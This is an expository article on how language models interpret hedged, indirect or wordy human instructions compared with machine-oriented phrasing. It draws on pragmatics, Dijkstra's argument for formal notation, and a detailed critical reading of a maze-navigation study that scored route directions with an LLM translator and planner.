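# Whether language models recover intent from wordy human instructions or need machine-oriented phrasing

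## How people give instructions and how a model turns them into action

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Companies now build these models into robots, coding tools, email assistants and medical chatbots, which take requests in ordinary language and act on them. Earlier machines accepted commands only in a fixed form, which users had to learn. How much language models reduce the need for such learning is disputed, because people talking to each other hedge, attach conditions, point to landmarks, count steps from memory and leave out whatever they think the listener already knows.

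Suppose that an office worker wants a delivery robot to fetch a parcel. She might put it like this:

> "Could you maybe get the parcel from the post room? It's down the corridor, about ten metres I think, on the left past the lift. If the door's shut, try reception."

A colleague in a hurry might say:

> "Parcel. Post room, left after the lift."

And someone used to programming machines might type:

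> "Move forward 10 m. Turn left 90 degrees. Move forward 2 m. Pick up the box. Turn 180 degrees. Move forward 2 m. Turn right 90 degrees. Move forward 10 m. Release the box."

The office worker names an object, a place, a landmark, a distance she is unsure of and a fallback. She does not say which parcel she means if there are several, or where it should end up. Her colleague leaves out the distance, the fallback and the verb. Without a verb, the instruction could mean either fetching the parcel or checking that it has arrived. The programmer lists every movement, including the return trip, but does not give their purpose. If the ten-metre estimate is wrong, the robot turns into a wall, and the list does not mention the post room or the lift, which could help it recover.

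The *intent* of an instruction is the outcome the speaker wants from giving it, stated or not. Here, she wants the right parcel on her desk. *Intent recovery* means working out that outcome from the words and the situation well enough to act on it. *Machine-oriented phrasing* is wording chosen to suit a system's parser or training data, such as a template, a formal notation or, as in the programmer's list, one explicit command per action. *Grounding* links a word or phrase to a particular object, place or action in the situation, such as "the lift" to those steel doors. *Decomposition* splits a compound request into separate actions, here going, picking up, coming back and handing over.

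*Underspecification* is the omission of information needed to identify the wanted result. If three parcels are lying in the post room, "the parcel" is underspecified, and even a fluent English speaker can't tell from the words which one is meant. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a survey of systems that people use to create things, notes that users may leave something open deliberately or because they never considered it. Sometimes even a better listener could not recover the speaker's intent, because the speaker has not formed it yet. In an invented example from *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a manager asks a colleague to look into "the Henderson account", rejects the resulting written risk analysis, and needs two more exchanges to discover that he wanted a short summary for a meeting.

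### What is said and what is meant

Speakers can leave so much out because listeners reason about why they said what they did. The standard account comes from the philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*. In one of his examples, a man standing by a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has *said* only that the garage exists, but he has *implicated*, in Grice's term, that it is open, or may be, and has petrol to sell. The driver infers this by assuming that the passer-by is cooperating, since the remark would be irrelevant unless he thought the garage might help.

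Grice calls the general assumption the cooperative principle and divides it into four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what they have grounds to believe, be relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly. To work out an implicature, a hearer uses the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, these maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties share all of this. A language model learns conventional meanings and a great deal of background knowledge from its training text. That text does not tell it about the corridor, the door or the labels on the parcels, and the speaker may wrongly assume that it knows about them.

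Grice is unsure whether saying too much breaks a rule or merely wastes time, but he notes that it may mislead hearers, who look for a point in the extra words. A robot whose software treats "about ten metres I think" as a specification makes a similar mistake.

When people make requests, they can also mean more than they literally say. Searle (1979), in *Indirect speech acts*, gives the example of a speaker who makes a request by stating "I want you to do it." The linguist Ruytenbeek, in *Indirect Speech Acts*, contrasts the direct "Open the window" with "Can you open the window?", which is literally a question about ability, and "It's cold in here", which mentions neither the window nor the action. According to a London Review of Books review of Searle's *Expression and Meaning*, a later chapter of the book attacks the idea that a sentence has a literal meaning independent of any context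 or background. The parcel example shows why this matters for machines. None of the three speakers asks for the parcel to arrive uncrushed, and the programmer relies on that assumption as much as the others do, even though his instructions are explicit.

Computer scientists studied how to recover a speaker's intent long before language models. In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, Perrault and Allen proposed that hearers recognise a speaker's actions, infer the goal behind them and help to achieve it, whether or not the speaker meant them to. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that many current models still interpret language literally when its meaning depends on context, although some leading models come close to human performance on selected tests of implicature.

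### How people instruct machines when nobody tells them how

Lukin, Pollard and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue*, examined how people instruct a robot when nobody prescribes their wording. Twenty participants explored a building by giving spoken instructions to a remote robot. They watched a map drawn from the robot's scanner data and could ask for still photographs, but had no video. They had a list of the robot's capabilities but no example commands. A hidden experimenter listened and replied for the robot, following a protocol, so the difficulties that arose came almost entirely from the instructions.

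The analysis distinguished an instruction's *verbosity*, the number of words in it, from its *structure*, the number of intents in it. An intent, in this study's narrower use, is a single action such as turning or taking a picture. A short instruction can contain more intents than a long one. For example, "stop. take a picture" has two intents in four words, while one sixteen-word instruction about reaching a doorway had a single intent. Of 1,981 instructions, 1,383 contained one intent and 598 contained more. Instructions averaged 7.3 words and ranged from 1 to 59.

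The researchers counted a miscommunication whenever the robot's next utterance asked for clarification or signalled that it could not comply. Miscommunication followed 8% of single-intent instructions and 18% of multi-intent ones. In total, it followed 216 instructions, or about 11% (the paper prints 16%, which does not match its own totals). Longer instructions also led to miscommunication more often, though length explained little of the variation. Longer instructions tended to contain several intents, and the researchers tested the two properties one at a time, so their data do not show that extra words alone caused miscommunication.

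Extra words did not reliably supply missing information. Some instructions failed because they lacked a detail, as when a user sent the robot "to your left" without giving a distance. Others failed because of ambiguous references, muddled order, physical impossibility or a wrong idea of what the robot could do. Among failed instructions, length did not predict the type of failure. Including a second intent occasionally helped. Lukin and colleagues suggest that a robot told to go through the door and photograph the chair can use the chair to work out which door the speaker meant.

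Individual participants averaged between 4 and 15 words per instruction. Instructions grew longer with practice, from an average of 6.1 words in training to 7.3 and then 8.1. Participants who trusted the robot more tended to give longer instructions. Experience may not fully explain the increase, since the main trials were also harder than the training, but participants did not shift towards terse, machine-like phrasing on their own.

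Chatbot users seem to leave more unsaid than they used to. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of indirect requests rose from 34.3% to 41.7%. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that never named the action (such as a pasted essay with no instruction to edit it) rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. Follow-up messages such as "Continue" account for part of that rise, but the share also rose among opening prompts, from 32.4% to 44.6%. Politeness cannot explain the rise, because polite markers declined over the same period. Šekrst and Karlić think that users have come to rely on the system to infer more. Their sample is not enough to confirm this, because people choose which conversations to share and the population of users changed greatly between the two years. People also leave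 things unsaid when they direct robots. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) discusses requests such as "I need room on this table."

### From words to action in four steps

The system takes four steps to get from the office worker's request to the parcel on her desk. It *interprets* the words, which includes recognising that "Could you maybe" introduces a request. It *fills in missing details* by using its surroundings, stored records or a sensible default, or by asking. It *plans* a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Then it *executes* the plan by turning wheels and closing a gripper or, if it is a software agent, by calling other programs.

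One language model may do the first three in a single pass. Other designs divide the work between a *translator*, a language model that turns free text into guidance or a specification another component can use, and a *planner*, which chooses the sequence of actions. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) used that division in a maze experiment under *partial observability*, meaning the agent sees only part of its surroundings and must act on what it sees and what it was told.

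Suppose the robot comes back with an empty tray. The system may have taken "try reception" for the main errand, and the receptionist had nothing. It may have understood the errand but wrongly assumed that the parcel bore the department's name, and so passed over the one with the office worker's own name on it. It may have understood both and planned a route through a fire door that the robot cannot open. Or the plan may have been sound and the gripper slipped. The office worker sees an empty tray in every case. Plainer wording would have prevented the confusion about reception, and telling the system whose name was on the parcel would have prevented the second mistake. No wording would have enabled the robot to open the fire door or stopped the gripper from slipping.

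*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested email assistants on the same tasks in different *linguistic styles*. Linguistic style is how a request is worded (its formality, certainty or sentence type), not the information it contains. In one test, a model answered questions from an email archive, and in the other two, agents carried out work with software tools. Indirect requests lowered the main model's score on all three tests, by 3.2 points on the archive questions and by 22.4 and 10.7 points on the agent tasks. Wordy requests had a statistically reliable effect only on the archive questions.

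Wordy requests reduced accuracy mainly by affecting the search tool. With a search method that matches words, padding pushed the right email out of the top five results and lowered accuracy by 26 points. With a learned search method, the right email appeared almost as often as before, and accuracy fell by only 3 points. Indirect requests caused wrong answers even when the model had the right email. Agents given indirect or formal requests mostly erred by leaving required actions undone, and took no more wrong actions than usual.

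Formal wording lowered these agents' scores by 13.9 and 12.2 points, and shortening the request lowered them by 9 points on one of the two agent tests, so the usual advice to write briefly and correctly would not have helped. These results call for some caution because the style variants were emails written by a language model rather than by real users, though Chen and colleagues checked that the meaning survived. An agent that does nothing after a hint may also have understood the wish but judged that nobody had asked it to act, and the scores do not distinguish this from a misreading.

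### Who should adapt to whom

Some researchers argue that the system should adapt to its users. Zhou and colleagues conclude that translators should recover intent from wordy human directions, "not speakers writing for the machine". Lukin and colleagues had argued in 2018 that training users in valid phrasing leaves them less attention for the task, because they must remember the approved form and worry about getting it wrong. In their data, one user averaged 4 words and another 15, so any single prescribed style will be unnatural to someone.

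The opposing position holds that precise notation is a benefit in itself, whatever machines can understand. *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, by the computer scientist Dijkstra (1979), is its classic statement. Dijkstra grants that a machine that took instructions in our native languages would carry more of the burden, but he denies that this would leave less work for us. The total amount of work isn't fixed, because communicating across an interface takes work too, and a badly chosen interface can increase the work on both sides. He therefore prefers narrow interfaces, which limit what passes between person and machine and so leave little to interpret.

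Dijkstra's second argument is that a formal text needs to obey only a few simple rules to be legitimate, and those rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary prose. He writes that the "naturalness" of our native tongues comes down to how easily we can use them to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He therefore calls formal symbols a privilege, because they let schoolchildren do what once took genius. In support, he gives a short history in which mathematics stagnated until Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole gave it notation. In an earlier note, he made a related complaint about programming languages designed to look like plain English. He warned that a reader who knows the problem but not programming will recognise the familiar words and approve the text without having checked it.

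Dijkstra suspected that machines programmable in natural language would be as difficult to build as to use. People now get working programs by describing them in English, so such machines can be built, but his doubt about using them has held up better. He also guessed that, if computing had begun with only natural language, the field would have spent most of its effort trying to get from there to a well-defined formal system. Šekrst and Karlić observe that technical users, unlike the general public, write ever longer and more explicit prompts, with worked examples and formatting rules. A preliminary sample from a forum where people trade prompting advice showed the opposite of their main results.

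The parcel example shows a limit of his argument. Formal rules catch an ill-formed command but not a false measurement or a missing purpose, so the programmer's list is well formed and still sends the robot into the wall. The example also supports his argument, because an order form with a required field for the name on the parcel would have exposed the gap before the robot moved. The hedged request did not expose it, and a skilled listener who guessed instead of asking would not have exposed it either.

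## Route directions through a maze, scored by a simulated listener

Zhou and colleagues passed ordinary human directions through a translator and a planner, then compared the results with how people judged and used the same directions. They built 24 small grid maps in the style of a video-game dungeon, each with a starting square and a hidden treasure. The maps in each of the 12 pairs differed only in small local details.

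Fifty people wrote the directions. Each of them saw all 24 maps in full and typed a message for a partner who could see only the nearby squares. The 1,200 messages averaged 21 words. The researchers asked for a message that would help "your partner", so the writers had no reason to phrase anything for a machine. Another 50 people rated the helpfulness of selected messages. A third group of 50 searched for the treasure without a message, and 150 more searched with one message per map. Both groups of searchers saw only their immediate surroundings. The researchers preregistered all four experiments.

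Everyone involved knew that the writer wanted the partner to reach the treasure. The study therefore tests whether a listener who already knows the goal can turn directions into the right moves, not whether the listener can interpret hints or infer unstated purposes.

### From a message to moves

The simulated listener uses DeepSeek-R1 (70B), an openly available language model, to translate each message into two kinds of guidance for the planner. A *policy prior* guides what the planner does by making some moves more likely than others in a given situation. A *value map* guides where it heads by giving each place a number for how promising it is. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a message that mentions the northwest and includes directions to go straight for a few metres and turn left. The policy becomes three commands (move straight, turn left, enter the room on the left), and the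 value map gives the northwest a high number.

The two kinds of guidance differ most when the listener takes a wrong turn. The listener can then no longer rely on "turn left", which is right only at the spot the speaker had in mind, but can still use the information that the treasure is in the northwest.

The planner then moves through the maze one step at a time, using the guidance and the squares around it to pick each move. If the guidance is unusable or keeps leading into dead ends, the agent has the translator compile the same message again, but it can't ask the writer anything. The new guidance can differ because a language model's output varies between runs. This may correct a misreading, but if the writer left out a turn, the translator can only guess again.

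The simulated listener may have more information than a human one. In the paper's notation, the translator's prompt draws on both the message and the "world", which includes the map, the start and the goal. Zhou and colleagues do not say how much of the map the prompt contained. If the prompt included the layout, the translator had help with grounding that the human searchers lacked.

### The score of a message

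The agent attempts a map several times with the same message, and a formula turns the results into a single number, the message's *utility*:

> U = −α × REPLAN − β × LEN + γ × SUCC

REPLAN is the average number of queries to the translator per attempt. LEN is the number of steps in the shortest successful attempt, or the maximum number allowed if every attempt failed. SUCC is the share of attempts that reached the treasure. The nonnegative weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts. The paper's text describes LEN as the length of the explanation, but the formula measures the length of the path, so a message's wordiness lowers its score only if it misleads the agent.

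In an invented example, the message is "Go right till you see a barrel, then head up. It's in the top right corner, I think." The translator might turn this into a policy of moving right as far as the barrel and then up, and a value map with high numbers in the top right. In this example, the agent makes five attempts with a limit of 60 steps.

| Attempt | Queries to the translator | Steps | Reached the treasure |
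|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 24 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 31 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 23 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 60 | No |

The agent made ten queries in five attempts, so REPLAN is 2. LEN is 22 and SUCC is 0.8. With invented weights of 1 for REPLAN, 0.1 for LEN and 10 for SUCC, the utility is −2 − 2.2 + 8 = 3.8. The third attempt's detour lowers the score only through its extra query, because LEN measures the best path. The failed attempt lowers the score through both the success rate and its five queries.

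If the writer had sent only "It's in the top right", the agent might have averaged three queries, succeeded twice and needed at least 30 steps. That message would score −3 − 3 + 4 = −2.

### The Rational Speech Act framework

Zhou and colleagues also use the formula to describe how a speaker chooses what to say. They adapt a rule from the *Rational Speech Act* framework, a family of models that expresses Grice's account of conversation in probabilities. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the framework with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may use a single word to refer to it.

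A *literal listener* who hears "blue" gives each of the two blue objects a probability of 1/2. A speaker who means the blue circle could say "blue", which leads this listener to the right object half the time, or "circle", which always does. Because "circle" is twice as likely to work, the model's speaker says it with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. A speaker who means the blue square is equally likely to say "blue" or "square".

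A *pragmatic listener* reasons backwards from those probabilities. On hearing "blue", this listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4, because somebody who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". The general rule for the speaker is:

> P(utterance | meaning) ∝ exp(λ × [ln P(meaning | utterance) − cost])

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", with the probabilities scaled to add up to one across all the available utterances. The probability inside the brackets is the literal listener's, and its logarithm measures how informative the utterance is. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) connects the parts of the model to Grice's maxims. Informativeness corresponds to giving enough information, and cost to being brief. The literal listener enforces truthfulness by giving zero probability to any meaning that would make the utterance false.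 The number λ (α in Degen's notation) sets how strongly the speaker favors utterances with higher utility. At zero, the speaker chooses utterances at random, and as λ grows, the speaker gets closer to always choosing the one with the highest utility.

For the maze, Zhou and colleagues replace everything in the brackets with U, so P(message | map) ∝ exp(λ × U). If λ is 1, a speaker choosing between the two invented messages sends the longer one about 330 times as often as the shorter one. If λ is 0.2, the speaker sends the longer one about three times as often.

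The replacement changes the speaker's goal from getting the listener to believe the right thing, as in the basic framework, to getting the listener to the treasure. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) argue for such a change with the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. If only reducing the friend's uncertainty mattered, mentioning a passing cloud would be as good as mentioning a car. A speaker concerned with the friend's decisions might say "Look both ways!"

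Their simulations also show that judging messages only by the actions they lead to can encourage false ones. Speakers who aimed at accurate beliefs always sent true messages, and their listeners chose the best option half the time. Speakers who aimed at a single best action sent true messages only 33% of the time, because exaggeration steered listeners better, and their listeners chose the best option 77% of the time. Those listeners then did worse when they used the same beliefs to make other choices. The maze formula has no term for truth either, so a message that called a barrel a box would lose no points if the agent still found its way.

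Degen notes the common criticism that these models work in toy settings, with a few utterances whose literal meanings the researcher must specify. Using a language model as translator relaxes that restriction, because it can compile any message people write. *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2018) had already applied pragmatic reasoning to route instructions from the listener's side. It gave a system that follows such instructions a model of how speakers describe routes, which substantially improved the system's performance. In one example, the system without the speaker model went through the wrong door and ended up in a room with no bed.

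Zhou and colleagues do not report whether the 50 writers' choices followed the speaker rule. They test whether U matches what people find helpful and can use.

### Ratings and paths

For each map, the researchers used the utility scores to select one "good", one "medium" and one "bad" message, 72 in all. Zhou and colleagues' example of a bad message is "Proceed as best you can to the top right of the map." The medium example is a list of arrow-key presses, most with counts. The good one begins "Go left until you hit a wood box" and continues from one wall or box to the next.

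People's ratings followed the same order, rising by about 18 points on a 100-point scale from one band to the next (95% interval 17.0 to 18.7). Having a message shortened people's path to the treasure by 7.7 steps on average, compared with searching unaided. Among those with a message, each move up a band shortened the path by 3.7 steps (interval 3.0 to 4.3). The ratings improved consistently across the maps, but the gain in path length varied between pairs of maps.

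Brevity did not explain the ratings. Zhou and colleagues compared utility with a score that favoured shorter messages and with a *direct-action* baseline, in which the language model read the message and the visible squares and named the next move without first producing a policy or a value map. They put all three scores into one statistical model, each scaled from 0 to 1 within a map. Going from the bottom to the top of the utility scale raised the predicted rating by 38 points, compared with 0.9 for brevity and 0.1 for direct action, neither of which was distinguishable from zero. Dropping the replanning term or the success term from the utility score worsened the fit most, and dropping path length worsened it less.

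Zhou and colleagues take the failure of the direct-action baseline as evidence that a listener model needs the intermediate guidance, but the baseline differed from the full model in other ways too. It had no option of a new compilation, and its score had no replanning term, one of the two terms that mattered most in the full model. Some language models are also poor at moving through mazes they can only partly see, whatever directions they get. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found, even at its highest reasoning setting. If the baseline's agent had similar trouble, its results would be a poor measure of a message's quality.

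### Steps, goals and mixtures

Writers adapted their messages to the layout of the maze. Zhou and colleagues found no relation between message length and distance to the treasure (a rank correlation of 0.08 across the 24 maps). Messages were longer on maps with a larger share of corridors and dead ends (0.73) and shorter on open maps with many junctions (−0.74). These are nearly the same finding, because squares with one or two exits count towards the first measure and those with three or more towards the second. The researchers attribute the pattern to mistakes being serious in a corridor but easy to repair in the open, where naming the goal is often enough. If they are right, the extra words in a long message were usually useful.

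Most messages mixed different kinds of guidance. In a keyword count, 75% of the 1,200 messages contained value words such as "center", and 75% contained step-by-step actions. Looser procedural guidance, such as "if you see X, do Y", appeared in 97%, so its presence hardly distinguishes one message from another.

For the rated messages, the researchers coded whether each one mainly gave a policy, a value signal or both:

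| Guidance in the message | Average rating out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Policy and value | 64.2 |
| Policy only | 62.5 |
| Value only | 25.0 |

People who received policy guidance took 25.1 steps on average, compared with 33.8 for people who received none. The small difference in ratings between mixed and policy-only messages could be due to chance (p = 0.106), but it grew on harder maps, where ratings of policy-only messages fell while those of mixed messages held up. Zhou and colleagues suggest that landmarks and goals help a listener who has lost the route work out where they are and plan again.

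Missing information could explain most of the low rating for value-only messages. A message like "top-left corner" leaves out the whole route, and the study didn't compare two phrasings of the same information. The rating therefore doesn't show that naming a goal is a bad way to give directions.

### Testing the agreement

The 72 rated messages are only 6% of the collection, and the researchers chose them from different bands of the score they were testing. A more drastic version of this, which keeps only the two ends of a range, is called the *extreme groups approach*. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, warn that it has several drawbacks that researchers often overlook. One is that it usually inflates standardised measures of how strongly two quantities are related, such as correlations, although it does not bias the slope of the line relating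 them (Preacher, 2015).

Zhou and colleagues kept a middle band, so their selection is milder, but the same concern applies. They report that ratings differed by 1.9 standard deviations between good and medium messages and by 2.6 between medium and bad. Those differences are probably larger than they would be for randomly chosen messages, many of which would have similar scores. But selection alone probably did not produce the agreement. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, which defends selective sampling, points out that it inflates real correlations but leaves a correlation of zero at zero on average.

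The narrow intervals around the results also call for caution. Fifty people rated the same 72 messages, giving 3,600 ratings, and the statistical models allowed for differences between people and between maps but not between individual messages. The intervals are therefore a better guide to how new raters would judge these messages than to how well the score would work on new messages. The averages can also hide messages on which people and the translator disagreed. All the scores come from one language model, the translator, so a different model might have ranked the messages differently.

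The raters also had the whole map in front of them, so unlike a listener in the maze, they could check a description against the layout and see where the treasure was. Someone with a map may approve of a precise count of steps without noticing how easily a person in a corridor could lose count. The 150 people who searched with a message did not have the map, so their shorter paths are better evidence that the score measures usefulness to a listener. For them, the difference between neighbouring bands was less than four steps.

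## Directions that people rated highly and the planner could not use

Of the 72 rated messages, 15 did well with the human raters but poorly with the simulated listener, and 19 did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues set the cutoffs at a helpfulness rating of 70 out of 100 from the raters and a 70% success rate for the simulated listener in reaching the treasure. The 34 messages that met only one cutoff make up nearly half the set, even though ratings and utility scores rose together on average.

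The two groups differ in length and in how they describe a route:

| | Passed only with people | Passed only with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | 15 | 19 |
| Average length in words | 35.1 | 16.8 |
| Average number of direction words, such as "left" | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Share with explicit step counts | 60% | 16% |

An invented message in the style of the first group is "Go up 3, then right 2, then up 4, then left 1, and you should be standing right next to it", and one in the style of the second is "Up to the barrel, then right to the wall". Zhou and colleagues think that people read the extra detail as a sign of care, while the translator turns it into "brittle commitments", exact moves that fail if anything is slightly off. They describe the messages that passed only with the model as terse and tied to landmarks. These compile cleanly, but people think they give too little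 information.

Both groups contain about 15 direction words per 100 words, so the longer messages have twice as many direction words only because they are twice as long. The groups differ more clearly in their use of step counts, which appear in nine of the 15 messages that passed only with people and in three of the 19 that passed only with the model. The other six messages that passed only with people contain no step counts, so step counts cannot explain why those messages failed with the model.

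### Four kinds of failure

Zhou and colleagues also looked for patterns in the messages that failed. They grouped messages into four overlapping types by length, density of direction words, certain cue words and how often the resulting plan failed. The counts for these types total far more than 72, so this analysis must cover the wider collection of 1,200 messages.

| Type of failure | Average words | Average direction words | Messages | Success rate |
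|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcomplicated | 38.1 | 3.2 | 151 | 40% |
| Direction overload | 27.4 | 4.8 | 131 | 46% |
| Overly compressed | 5.9 | 0.6 | 61 | 19% |
| Spatial ambiguity | 14.2 | 0.4 | 10 | 13% |

*Overcomplicated* messages are long, with several clauses and conditions of the form "if you see X, then Y, unless Z". An invented example is "If you see a barrel, turn left, unless there's a wall behind it, in which case keep going." The translator has to produce a policy that sends the agent left at some barrels and past others. If the exception gets lost, the agent turns left at every barrel. The faulty policy still looks valid, so nothing triggers a request for a new one until the agent has hit several dead ends. Zhou and colleagues say that the translator can't reliably parse such structures. But they did not test the same directions with and without the nested conditions, and these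 messages are also the longest of the four types, so the effects of length and conditions are hard to separate.

*Direction overload* is a string of turn-by-turn commands, such as "go up 3, then right 2, then down 4". Each command works only if the agent is standing where the previous one should have left it, so after one misplaced step, the agent starts every later command from the wrong spot.

*Overly compressed* messages average six words and leave out needed details. An agent told only "top-left corner" has a rough destination but no route, so it searches. These messages are underspecified, so rephrasing them would help only if it added information.

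*Spatial ambiguity* is a grounding failure in which the message names a region without a landmark to locate it, as in "somewhere near the middle". The translator has to guess which squares to mark as promising. Each time a guess fails, the agent has the message compiled again, which produces another guess and lowers the utility score.

In Zhou and colleagues' table, the two most frequent types are both longer than the collection's average of 21 words. Overcomplicated messages average 38 words and direction-overloaded ones 27. The paper remarks that these two types "fall at opposite ends of length and directive density", but the table does not support this for length, where the opposite ends are the overcomplicated and the overly compressed messages. The remark fits density better, since direction words are about twice as frequent in the direction-overloaded messages as in the overcomplicated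 ones.

Long messages account for most of the failures in the table because there are so many of them, but short messages failed at a higher rate. Attempts based on overly compressed messages failed 81% of the time, compared with 60% for overcomplicated messages and 54% for overloaded ones. Cutting wordy directions to six words to help the translator would probably have made things worse.

The types' low success rates are partly a result of the coding, because one of the criteria for coding the messages was how often a plan failed. Zhou and colleagues also give no success rate for the whole collection, so it is hard to say how far below normal 40% or 46% is.

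The difficulty of the mazes may also explain why long messages failed. On the hardest map, the simulated listener succeeded only 4.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that direction overload was the main cause of failure there, and they explain that a single misplaced step does more harm in long corridors. But writers wrote more for maps with many corridors and dead ends, so long messages would cluster on the maps where any message was likely to fail. The paper does not report a comparison of long and short messages within the same map, which would help separate the effect of message length from that of the maze.

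It is also unclear whether all of these are failures of *translation*, as the paper calls them. The success rate depends on every stage from the writer's counting to the planner's last move. If a writer typed "up 3" where the opening was four squares away, a faithful translation would send the agent into a wall. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the step counts were correct.

### How one wrong step spreads

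Small errors add up quickly. Suppose the system carries out each direction correctly 90% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the attempt. A message with two directions then succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and one with five succeeds about 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time.

This is only an illustration, because nobody measured accuracy per direction in the maze study, but two and five are close to the average numbers of direction words in the two groups, and the 70% cutoff falls between 59% and 81%. In the example, the system handles each direction equally well in both messages, and the long message misses the cutoff only because it contains more directions that the system could get wrong. So a low success rate for long messages doesn't by itself show that wordiness made the translator less accurate.

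The result is also very sensitive to how good the system is:

| Accuracy per direction | Two directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% |

A five-direction message would pass at about 93% per direction. On these assumptions, a modestly better translator would remove most of the gap between the two kinds of message without people changing how they write.

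*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how language models carry out long tasks, uses the same assumptions to make a similar point: once accuracy per step is high, small gains in it greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. Its experiments did not fully match those assumptions, because the models' accuracy did not stay constant over a long task and they sometimes corrected their own mistakes. The maze agent can also recover, by having the message compiled again, but its errors may not be independent. If the writer miscounted, the same wrong number goes into every attempt and every new compilation.

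A landmark stops an error from carrying into later moves. For example, a corridor might have an opening on the right after four squares, with a barrel beside it. If the writer miscounts and types "up 3, right 2, up 4", the agent stops one square short, finds a wall on its right, and cannot tell whether the count or its own position is wrong. If it skips the impossible move and continues with "up 4", it walks past the opening. With "up to the barrel, then right", the agent keeps going until it sees the barrel, no matter how many squares that takes or whether it started one square too low.

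In the arithmetic above, if landmarks let the agent catch and repair half of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls from 10% to 5% per direction. The agent then follows all five directions correctly 77% of the time instead of 59%. Landmarks can also fail, since the agent may stop at the wrong barrel if there are two.

Zhou and colleagues' medium and good examples, the arrow-key message and the message about wood boxes, show the same contrast in real directions. The medium message is 49 words long and the good one 51, and each contains seven direction words. The good message scored in the top band of utility, even though it resembles a case of direction overload in its length and number of directions. The difference is that nearly every move in it ends at a wall or a box. One pair, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, can't establish a rule, but it shows that a long message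 full of directions can suit this translator.

### Whether people prefer what the planner handles worst

The cutoff shows only that each of the 15 messages got the agent to the treasure in less than 70% of attempts. A message that succeeded 65% of the time would count among them, and so would one that never succeeded. Zhou and colleagues do not give the group's average success rate, so the 15 messages do not show that the explanations people like best are the worst ones for the machine.

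People also gave low ratings to most of the messages that worked worst for the planner. Overly compressed messages had a success rate of 19%, and raters gave low marks to messages that only named a goal or region. Ratings rose with utility, so people did not generally prefer the messages the planner handled worst.

A fixed cutoff also creates some disagreements. A message with a success rate of 69% and a rating of 71 counts as a disagreement between people and the model, although the two measures hardly differ. Difficult maps can add more. The researchers chose a good, a medium and a bad message for every map, including the one where the average success rate was 4.7%. Even the best message for that map may have fallen short of 70%. If people rated it highly, it would count as passing only with people, even though they and the model agreed about which message was best.

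One reason to take the disagreement more seriously is that few messages may have passed with both people and the model. Fifteen passed with people alone and 19 with the model alone. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about ten messages would have passed both tests. (About 28 would also fit, but then most messages would have passed each test.) Zhou and colleagues don't report how many passed both, but they call their cutoffs of 70 and 0.7 "top-quartile", and a quarter of the 72 messages is 18. That can't be exact for the model, since 19 messages passed with the model alone, but if it is roughly right, only a handful passed both. The two measures would then agree on which messages are poor but largely disagree on which are excellent. This would be a more interesting result than the strong reading, but the published numbers neither confirm it nor rule it out.

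### Whether the highly rated messages helped anyone

The raters could see the full map, so a high rating does not show that a person in the maze found the treasure faster. The study has the data to check this, with about 50 searches for each of the 72 messages. But the paper reports path lengths by band and by type of guidance, not for the 15 messages that passed only with people or the 19 that passed only with the model.

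The reported evidence is mixed. Step-by-step guidance was associated with shorter paths, and messages with five direction words almost certainly contain such guidance. But the map may have led raters to overvalue step counts.

Research on other kinds of instructions suggests that the ratings may not be reliable. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions with the help of plans written by language models. For each question, participants saw two plans and picked the one they thought would help them more. The software then gave them one of the two at random and recorded whether they answered correctly and how long they took. From 4,388 attempts, the researchers worked out which plan in each pair had actually helped.

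Participants' preferences predicted which plan was more helpful less than 63% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. People were also about equally successful with the plans they had preferred and the plans they had rejected, so the mismatch did not come from different plans suiting different people. Balepur and colleagues examined 129 cases in which users had preferred the less helpful plan and inferred that people missed unexpected flaws, favored steps that looked appealing, and disliked unfamiliar methods.

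Maths plans differ from route directions, and the results for the two conflict on brevity. Participants in the plan study tended to favour it, whereas in the maze study it did not predict ratings. The maze ratings were also a better guide than the plan preferences, since messages in the higher-rated bands produced shorter paths on average. But 15 of the messages were selected because the raters and the model disagreed about them, and for these the raters' opinion alone is weak evidence that the messages worked.

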